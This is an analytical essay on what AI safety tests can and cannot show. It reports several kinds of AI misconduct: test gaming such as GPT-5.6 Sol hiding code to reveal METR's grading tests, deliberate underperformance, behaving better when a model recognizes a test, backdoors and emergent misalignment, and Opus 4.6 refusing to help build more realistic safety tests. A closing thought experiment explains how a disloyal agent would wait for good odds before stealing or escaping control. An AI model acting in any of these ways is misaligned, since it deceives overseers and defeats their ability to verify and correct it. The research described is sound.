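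The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues ran 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times each and had GPT-5.4 score the replies from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test when a question looked more test-like internally. The rank correlation between the internal measure and the reply scores never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

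Adding the test-like direction to a model's activations made the model talk about tests more. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The experiment did not measure whether the models also behaved more safely.

Frontier models can also recognize a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words and found signs that the model recognized a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from the Opus 4.6 card in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model often distinguishes tests from real use without saying so. A low rate of remarks about being tested is therefore weak evidence that a model took a test for real use.

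### Experiments that suppress awareness

To find out whether awareness affects conduct, researchers have to change the awareness and keep the situation the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues note that the model's rate of remarks about testing had risen from 20% to 80% over its training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that internal features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had also grown stronger. (A feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to a recognizable idea.)

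Anthropic's researchers suppressed these features while the model worked through the test scenarios. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they also used directions taken from pairs of statements, one calling a scenario fictional and the other real. The model mentioned testing much less often, and in some cases misaligned behavior became more common.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that, under every form of suppression the company tried, the model's conduct was still at least comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and typically better. The features also predicted a small part of the variation in misconduct among trials in which the model did not mention testing. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested influenced some of the model's conduct even when unspoken, but that its improvement during training also had other causes.

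The card notes that this does not require strategic deception, since recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. That would reflect better on the model's motives, but the test result would still be misleading, because a model that gets this reminder only in tests will behave worse in real use.

Suppressing features is imprecise. It may make a model less alert to suspicious content in general, including real fraud, so some of the added misconduct could come from lost vigilance rather than lost awareness of the test.

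In work published in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme. The models then took covert actions less often in tests, but they also became more aware of their situation. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose substantially, and when they introduced such reasoning, the rate fell. Vishwarupe and colleagues infer that part of the apparent improvement depended on this awareness. They do not treat the higher rate as an estimate of the rate in deployment, which differs from a test in many other ways.

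Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model also improved in scenarios that could have occurred in identical form after release, where it could not have known it was being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on testing significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations could largely separate tests from real use, but that awareness had "only modest behavioral effects". Heidari and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that point in different directions, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* and *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. Both could be right, since the effect could be small on average but large in the scenarios that most resemble published safety tests.

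### Results that evaluators withheld

Some evaluators have withheld results because a model appeared to recognize that it was being tested. Anthropic's earlier system cards reported how models behaved in three kinds of contrived scenario that gave them a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic did not report the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it often remarked on testing in all three, and the company did not trust the model's behavior there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

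Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Heidari and colleagues, citing an Anthropic system card, report that an outside evaluator later declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's frequent remarks about testing made the evaluations unreliable. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, names the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Opus 4.6, and complains that the card mentions the episode only as a procedural footnote.

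The complaint is reasonable. A reader who compares system cards might not notice that an assessment is missing, and could easily assume that it found no problems. Anthropic's count of remarks had improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so readers who relied on that measure alone would have thought the problem was shrinking.

### Better tests and narrower claims

One response is to make the tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues showed with a simulator that this can work for ordinary coding tasks. But because newer models were better at spotting tests in *EvalDetectBench*, developers will have to recheck a simulation's realism for each model. Models may also refuse to help make tests more realistic. Opus 4.6 declined to write software for disguising test prompts, on the grounds that this would be deceptive and undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic says it has reduced refusals of reasonable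 requests for help with AI safety research from around 60% in its 4.5 models to 14% in Opus 4.6.

Developers can also compare how often a model misbehaves in tests and in real traffic, as OpenAI did for ordinary faults, but only if the misbehavior is common enough in traffic to measure.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators narrow their claims when they know or suspect that conduct differs between tests and real use. They define the evaluation differential for a given behavior as

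$$ED = P_T - P_D,$$

where $P_T$ is its rate when a model meets a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and $P_D$ its rate when the same tasks come in contexts like deployment. An average over both contexts cannot reveal the differential. A model that always shows the behavior in tests and never in deployment has an average of 50% over an equal mixture, and so does a model that shows it half the time everywhere. An ordinary suite reveals even less, since it may contain no deployment-like contexts at all.

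Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of similar situations after release. If other evidence suggests that recognizing a test lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in deployment would be 25% and the claim would be false, though a claim of a different form might still hold.

| Claim about the payment agent | What survives if tests and real use differ |
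|---|---|
| It can recognize a forged invoice | It did so under test conditions |
| It mishandles 1% of invoices | The rate holds in test-like conditions and, if the direction of the difference is known, limits the rate elsewhere on one side |
| It sends unapproved payments in at most 10% of cases | Nothing about deployment, if the difference is large enough to carry the rate past 10% |
| Any of these, when nobody can measure the difference | A weakened claim, until better evidence arrives |

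To measure how much a model's behavior differs between tests and real use, an auditor states the claim precisely, reruns the tasks in a deployment-like setting, and removes suspected cues one at a time to see which ones change the behavior. This requires a setting that the model treats as real, and a developer who could build one would use it for the original tests. The proposal is most useful when nobody has built such a setting, because the auditor must then label the claim "undetermined" instead of accepting a clean score as an answer.

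### Situations that may always look like tests

Souly and colleagues suspect that no simulator can remove every cue that a task is a test. Many of the risks they study arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably do not yet give to models, so being given such work is good evidence to a well-informed model that it is being tested. Some tasks exist only as tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues see no deployment context to compare them with.

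Even if tests were perfectly realistic, a model would still have reason to suspect it was being tested. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 simulated chances to switch off its own monitoring unnoticed, and ten real chances arise after release. If the model could not tell them apart, any given chance would be 1,000 times as likely to be a test as to be real.

This suspicion does not invalidate the result if the model would be equally suspicious in the real situation. Souly and colleagues make this point about tasks that are equally common in testing and in deployment. If the payment agent holds a payment because it assumes every silent supervisor is a script, it will also hold the payment when a real supervisor is on leave.

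Passing a test suite cannot rule out bad behavior triggered by a sign that testers cannot copy. For example, a payment agent with internet access might see that a real supplier had publicly confirmed receiving payment, which no simulated supplier could do. If the agent behaved badly only after such a confirmation, it would pass every simulated test. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent can look up, but this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

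A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real emergency for a test. In its card for Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, Anthropic says that when a real case seems outlandish, it is safer for the model to voice doubts than to "play along with potentially harmful actions". That is true if the model stops to ask, but a model that decides the situation isn't real and carries on could do damage it would otherwise have avoided.

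## What a failed capability test says about what a model cannot do

Suppose the payment company wants to claim that its agent cannot forge a supervisor's approval. Testers build a copy of the approval system, tell the agent to get a payment through without a supervisor, and let it try 50 times. A single success shows that the agent can do it, but 50 failures show only that it did not succeed with these instructions and tools.

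*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical examples of the task. It possesses the capability if it would perform well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. For example, a tester measuring a model's French vocabulary may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not paste in a French dictionary. The danger depends on the capabilities a model possesses, but a test measures only those it exhibits.

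### Lower and upper bounds

Passed tests set a lower bound on a model's capability. Barnett and Thiergart infer that security measures must guard against at least what a model has demonstrated, and that nobody can say how much further those measures should go. They see no principled way to tell whether evaluators have brought out a model's best performance. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a certain type. That rose to 71% when other researchers gave it a better scaffold (the software around a model), and to 100% when they also allowed it several attempts.

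The number of attempts matters whenever someone can check the result and try again. If the payment agent can forge an approval in 2% of attempts, there is about a 36% chance that 50 test attempts will all fail. Someone who could try 200 times would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from what it reads during a task. A model that narrowly fails a test of each component of a dangerous task might therefore learn what it lacks while attempting the whole task, even though its test results make it look safe.

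How much the missing upper bound matters depends on who would use the capability. If the worry is human misuse, evaluators only need to find what attackers could get the model to do. A developer can give its evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. These may be enough against amateurs but not against a government with specialists. They disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them, so a claim about misuse depends partly on the company's security. If the worry is that the model will act on its own, outdoing human attackers isn't enough. Evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that they have.

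Tests can set an upper bound on a model that falls far short of the danger, so their conclusion that tests cannot set upper bounds at all is too strong. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of software tasks that take skilled people 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor in its ability to automate AI research or copy itself beyond human control. Better elicitation might have doubled or tripled the estimate without changing that judgment. This margin for error shrinks with each more capable model.

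### What an inability claim assumes

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions that must hold for a failed test to support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Each of these assumptions can be false for the payment agent.

| Assumption | For the claim that the agent cannot make an unapproved payment | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators brought out the model's best performance | No better instructions or tools would have let the agent forge an approval | A tester with more time finds instructions that work |
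| The test tasks are necessary steps | Any forgery requires the skills that the testers measured | The agent reuses an old approval, which requires none of them |
| The evaluators considered every route to the harm | Forging an approval is the only way to get a payment through without one | The agent persuades a clerk to record an approval |

Evaluators rarely test a dangerous act directly. They use safer or cheaper proxy tasks, such as a biology quiz in place of work on a weapon. Failing the quiz is evidence that a model cannot do the dangerous work only if that work requires the knowledge in the quiz. Easy proxies are best for this purpose, because failing an easy necessary step rules out more than failing a hard one, but models soon pass them. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the biology benchmark LAB-Bench appeared in July 2024,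 and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. This score did not show that o1-preview could help make a weapon, but it meant that those questions could no longer be used as evidence that it could not.

The list of routes to harm should include those that exist before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that thieves can steal a model, and employees can misuse it, as soon as it exists. If a model fails a capability test the week before launch, the result doesn't show what a stronger version could have done for someone inside the company a month earlier.

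Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, if they understand the threats at least as well as the attackers do. They see no prospect of this for a model acting on its own, because it may notice routes to harm that no human has thought of and may not need the skills that a proxy measures. They want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, and to halt development when the reasons are inadequate.

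### Fine-tuning as a check on elicitation

Evaluators can partly test the assumption about elicitation by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on the task itself. A few correct examples are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from scratch, but they may be enough to bring out a skill the model already has. If the score rises sharply after a handful of examples, the original test underestimated the model. If the score stays low after thorough training, the evidence that the model cannot do the task is much stronger than it was after prompting alone.

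To test how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models with skills they knew were hidden. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skills without using the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code.

On tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one subject usually restored performance in the others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject in which the team had hidden nothing did little to restore the hidden skill.

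The method worked less well with worse demonstrations. When a weaker model supplied them, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed well below their hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When evaluators could not demonstrate the task but could recognize a correct answer, they could use reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. This recovered most of the skill only if the locked model sometimes succeeded without the password. In mathematics, the locked model imitated such a poor model that it made few good attempts to reward.

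These results are most reassuring about skills that people already have and can demonstrate. Nobody can write demonstrations of an attack that no human has invented, and Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning fails in such cases. The hidden skills were also artificial. A small experiment suggested that recovering skills hidden during a model's original training takes two to four times as many examples as recovering those hidden afterwards, though the number was still small.

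### Auditors against models that underperform on purpose

A developer can try to find out whether a model is deliberately holding back, as well as how much it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could tell. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests by imitating a weaker model. The other three did not hold back, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the underperformers.

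| Stage | Time allowed | What the auditors could do | Models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 person-hours | Read transcripts, vary prompts, inspect internal activations | 1 of 5 |
| Two | 80 further person-hours | Also fine-tune the models | 2 of 5 |

After the first stage, the auditors were confident that one model was fit for release, but it was one of the two underperformers. They were also at least 90% sure that each of the three honest models was underperforming. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two or three of the five correctly on average. One of the honest models was a copy of the small model the auditors used as their trusted point of comparison, with extra layers that only made it look larger. They expected better performance from a model of its apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

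Fine-tuning on one correct example from a test raised both underperformers to at least their hidden level on that test, though the team confirmed this for the second model only after the game. During the game, the auditors did not have time to train the second model on the one test where it held back. They trained it on other tests, saw no improvement, and lowered their suspicion from 93% to 49%. The same training raised an honest model's score by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves.

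Adding random noise to a model's weights also failed to show when a model was holding back, although earlier work had found that it could raise the scores of such models. In the auditing game, the best score with noise was about 9% higher than the original on tests where a model underperformed and 4% higher elsewhere, too small a gap to tell the cases apart.

Forensic psychologists test patients who may be faking an impairment by asking multiple-choice questions and looking for scores below chance. Somebody who guesses on 200 four-option questions will get about 50 right, and will get 35 or fewer less than one time in a hundred. A person who scores that low has probably recognized many of the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this with small language models instructed to do badly. The models didn't avoid the right answers, and one of them, Llama-3-8B, mostly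 favored certain positions in the list of options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examined that pattern as a possible warning sign of deliberate underperformance, but notes that a sophisticated model could imitate an honest model's spread of answers as well as its score.

Ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often audits fail in general. The underperformance was also built into the models. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist the training meant to expose it. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to remove any underperformance by fine-tuning on the task itself, instead of relying on detecting it.

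This advice is sound for a capability claim, because the evaluator can use the higher of the two scores without knowing why the first was low. If fine-tuning has taught the model something new, the estimate is too high, which is safer than underestimating. Fine-tuning reveals much less about what the model is trying to do, because removing the underperformance doesn't explain its cause.

### One model, three time horizons

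Success in a test can also be hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using the same measure as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often completed tasks by breaking the rules. Once, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work, and another time it extracted source code that contained the answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold, and it published three estimates of the time horizon.

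| Treatment of runs in which METR detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

Each rule has a defect. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Discarding the run left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Under METR's usual rule, the interval spans a factor of eight, but the choice of rule moves the estimate by a factor of more than 20. No interval in the table includes that uncertainty.

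Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while an estimate of 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR regards neither figure as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The claim that the model lacked these abilities therefore depended on an expectation that one model would not suddenly become far more capable than the others, and METR's own test neither confirmed nor refuted that claim.

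OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Capability claims and held-out accuracy

A demonstrated capability is better supported than a classifier's accuracy in one respect, because the finding doesn't depend on how often each situation arises. A classifier's 8% error rate on photographs from one camera may not hold for another. If the payment agent forges an approval once, we know it can do so whichever invoices the company receives next year, and anyone who gives the same agent the same instructions and tools can expect to see the forgery again sooner or later.

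An evaluator can also try harder to elicit a capability than users would in deployment, by removing the safeguards, fine-tuning the model and allowing unlimited attempts. If the model still fails, the evaluator has good reason to expect that users with fewer resources will fail too. Held-out validation has no comparable safety margin, because a sample either comes from the distribution of interest or does not.

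A claim of inability has weaker support than held-out accuracy in most other ways. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bar for a classifier's accuracy, but nothing similar covers methods that nobody has tried. A better scaffold may later show that the same weights are more capable than the tests suggested. A model can also deliberately underperform on a test, which a classifier doesn't do. In the auditing game, a strong model and a weak one gave such similar answers that reading them did not separate the two. Fine-tuning did, because it changed the model and so produced behavior that the original tests could not elicit.

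### When developers stop claiming that a model cannot

Around the start of 2025, Transformer's article on evaluation reported that AI companies were implicitly relying on low test scores to justify their releases. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, predicted then that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". For OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, these arguments lasted somewhat longer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that threshold. By September 1 it had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

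OpenAI stopped claiming inability in August, more than three weeks before it made the positive finding. That order suits the asymmetry between success and failure, because a developer that waits for proof of a dangerous capability may not get it until someone else demonstrates the capability. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic likewise no longer claims inability at CB-1 and still makes that argument only for CB-2, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

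OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after the September finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the case for release on stronger protections against harmful actions in cyberspace. This replaces the claim that the model cannot do the harm with the claim that the safeguards will stop users from getting it to do the harm. Both are claims that people with given resources cannot get the model to do the harm, and testers support both by trying and failing. Testers may still have missed a method that works, which would now be a way past the safeguards.

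Unlike incapacity, safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may flag such work as misuse, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. Tighter safeguards interrupt more legitimate customers, which gives a company a commercial reason to loosen them again.

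Safeguards on a released product don't limit what the model does inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the evidence about Astra to an incident involving Hugging Face, and reports more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Redwood Research develops control evaluations for this problem. Human testers play the part of a model that wants to defeat the safety measures, propose strategies for it, and check whether the model could carry them out. They don't need to establish what the model actually wants. Shlegeris compares this approach to that of banks, which assume that some tellers are dishonest and arrange the work so that those tellers can't easily steal.

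It does need to establish that a hostile model would fail, which is another claim about what a model cannot do and rests on its own assumptions about elicitation and coverage. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the industry was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. If the payment agent can forge approvals and the bank's checks would catch only some of them, the company has to argue that the agent will not try.

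## What good conduct in tests says about a model's goals

The claim that an agent will not try to forge an approval is a claim about its goals. Attributing a goal to a model means predicting its actions by assuming that it acts to bring about a certain outcome, even in situations where nobody has observed it. The model doesn't need feelings or an objective written in its code for this. Saying that an agent aims to pay only what its supervisor accepts goes beyond a record of 2,000 approval requests, because it also predicts what the agent will do when it could fake an approval.

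Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. They compare two explanations of an observed sequence of actions $\tau$. Either the policy is an "agent" that pursues some reward function $R$, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule and pursues nothing. If the sequence is more probable on the agent explanation, they treat the policy as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then shows how plausible each candidate goal is:

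$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is the plausibility of the goal before anyone watches the agent, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would act this way. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every observed situation have the same $p(\tau \mid R)$, so the observations don't change the odds between them. This was the case for the cautious and permissive payment agents.

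Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged everywhere. The ambiguity matters when two goals favor the same behavior in every situation the agent has met but different behavior in a new one.

Langosco and colleagues also checked, on a small grid, that their method detects whether a policy has a goal, regardless of whether the goal is the right one. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that kept walking to the target's old location after the target had moved, the same as it gave to a policy that found the target wherever it was. It gave only 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed.

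### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right end of every training level, and the trained agent reached it reliably.

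Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random spots. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its behavior in training had fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. The team calls this failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers intended.

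It is easy to misjudge an agent's goal from its score. In a replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which looks like partial success. But a scripted player that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

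"Go right" was itself a guess about the agent's goal, since an agent heading for the wall at the end of the level would have behaved the same way. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward to expect from a situation, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. Two parts of one trained system had learned different substitutes for the intended goal, so it may be wrong to assume that a model has a single goal.

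In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the team reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of the keys. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were useful only for opening chests. A more powerful system could make the same mistake with money or access to computers.

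More varied training largely prevents the CoinRun failure. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Both remedies are easy to apply, but someone must first suspect that the coin's position matters.

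Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove that requirement with a proprietary algorithm that automatically looks for alternative goals. It produced two candidates from unlabelled images of the new levels, matching "get the coin" and "go right". A person then had to choose between two pictures, because the training rewards could not settle the choice. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Results from one game are weak evidence for the company's claim that the method could scale to a full solution.

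### Misconduct that standard questions miss

A language model's goals are hard to study. One approach is to plant a bad disposition and see whether safety training removes it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers. Because the researchers planted the behavior deliberately, the experiment shows that it can persist but not how often ordinary training would create it.

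Later work comes closer to that question because the misconduct spread beyond what the researchers had trained. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Researchers usually measure it by the share of bad answers to eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

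In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three methods of preventing misalignment: mixing the bad training examples with good ones, adding good training afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behavior appears acceptable or requested. The team asked the models the usual questions, then repeated them with an added feature that recalled the training data. For instance, one dataset consisted of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, and the altered questions mentioned the sea.

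| Training | Model | Bad answers, standard questions | Bad answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisoned fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| Chats mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Chats mixed with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Chats mixed with 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
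| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

So a model whose training data was 90% insecure code could pass the standard test almost perfectly. The cues that triggered bad behavior were also ordinary. The recipe model responded to a question about a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and the code models responded to a request to format the answer like code.

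The remedies can still help. After training on 10,000 helpful chats, the model gave bad answers only 0.41% of the time even with the cue, though that was about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4o showed almost no effect from the teaching data that affected GPT-4.1. Changing the training prompts also worked better when the model learned from its own outputs. In one such test with GPT-4.1, the original training prompt brought out bad answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the model learned from another model's outputs.

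Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, and an auditor who knew the training data could guess most of the cues. But they worry that real training data may contain a few bad examples among many good ones, the mixture that produced this pattern.

Standard questions can also miss misconduct that needs no cue. Anthropic had found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved elsewhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AISI team (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and gave them six tests. One small model gave bad answers to 2.5% of the standard questions but misbehaved 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague.

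A second copy, trained the same way with a different random seed, scored 3.5% and 39%. It also disrupted monitoring more often than the first copy, at 10% against 4%. This divergence in conduct is similar to the divergence that D'Amour and colleagues found between image classifiers.

However, the link between cheating and wider misconduct was inconsistent. Some models learned to cheat without behaving much worse elsewhere. The effect of cheating on the small model is uncertain because its comparison copy, trained where cheating was impossible, also drifted slightly toward misconduct.

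*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) notes that methods for evaluating emergent misalignment have barely changed since its discovery, and that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in entirely different ways. The paper's benchmark covers eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, compares each result with that of harmless training, and checks that the model has not simply become less capable. Measurements like these would help an evaluator describe a model's misconduct, but the evaluator would still have to choose which situations to test.

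### The chance that nobody can rehearse

Researchers can move the coin in CoinRun with no risk beyond a lost game. Other situations are harder to recreate in a test. A model might one day have a real chance to copy itself to computers its developer does not control, or to disable the process by which people correct it. If the model had goals its developers would reject, it would do better to behave well while they could retrain it, and to act on those goals only when it was likely to succeed.

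A developer cannot test whether a model would escape control by giving it a real chance to escape, because a model that took the chance would already be out of control. The test has to be simulated, and a model that recognizes the simulation has no reason to act because it would gain nothing. The developer therefore gets its first reliable observation only when the model has its first real opportunity, which is too late to be useful.

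Korzekwa wrote in 2023 that an AI whose goals conflict with human interests has an incentive to avoid behavior that reveals those goals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply the same point to regulation. They argue that recent laws and guidelines call for evidence that a model has no hidden objective, which behavioral tests cannot supply. They accept behavioral tests as evidence for narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

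A thought experiment with the payment agent shows how much depends on the model being patient. Suppose that one in ten of the agents the company might have trained is disloyal, and would move the company's money to an account of its own if the odds were good enough. If success is worth $G$ to the agent and getting caught costs it $L$, it acts when its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

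An agent that would lose three times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding waits for a chance above 75%.

The company tests the agent with some tempting opportunities. The best appear to offer a 60% chance of success, and the agent takes none. A year later, the bank's checks fail on a night when no supervisor is on duty, and the chance of success is 95%. The clean record rules out disloyal agents that would act on a 60% chance, but not those that would act only on a better chance, up to 95%. How much the tests reduced the risk depends on how many disloyal agents are of the second kind.

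| Thresholds of disloyal agents | Risk of theft that night, before the tests | Risk after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0% and 100% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 90% of them between 60% and 95%, the rest split equally below and above | 9.5% | 9.0% |

An agent that resists smaller temptations may still steal when faced with a larger one. Whether good conduct in tests makes theft much less likely depends on what kinds of agent training produces, which logic alone cannot settle. Agents that misjudge their odds or act on impulse would give in at widely varying levels of temptation, so tests would catch many of them. Agents that plan well and expect to lose everything if caught would mostly steal only when the temptation was large. More convincing temptations would help tests catch both kinds, provided the agents believed they were real.

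### Milder cases, stable character and slips

A disposition usually shows in behavior before the stakes are high. An employee who would empty the company's account is likely to have padded some expenses first. A disloyal model also can't wait indefinitely for perfect odds, because developers replace their models every few months. That pressure makes it willing to act on worse odds, so it is easier to catch. The CoinRun agent's goal became clear as soon as the coin moved, without a high-stakes test.

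The reply is strong for models that pursue the wrong goal without hiding it, as the CoinRun agent did. It is weaker for a model that treats small and large opportunities differently because it is planning ahead. Misconduct doesn't have to increase with the stakes. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, it depended on whether a question resembled the training data, and some questions, such as one about a fishing trip, had nothing at stake.

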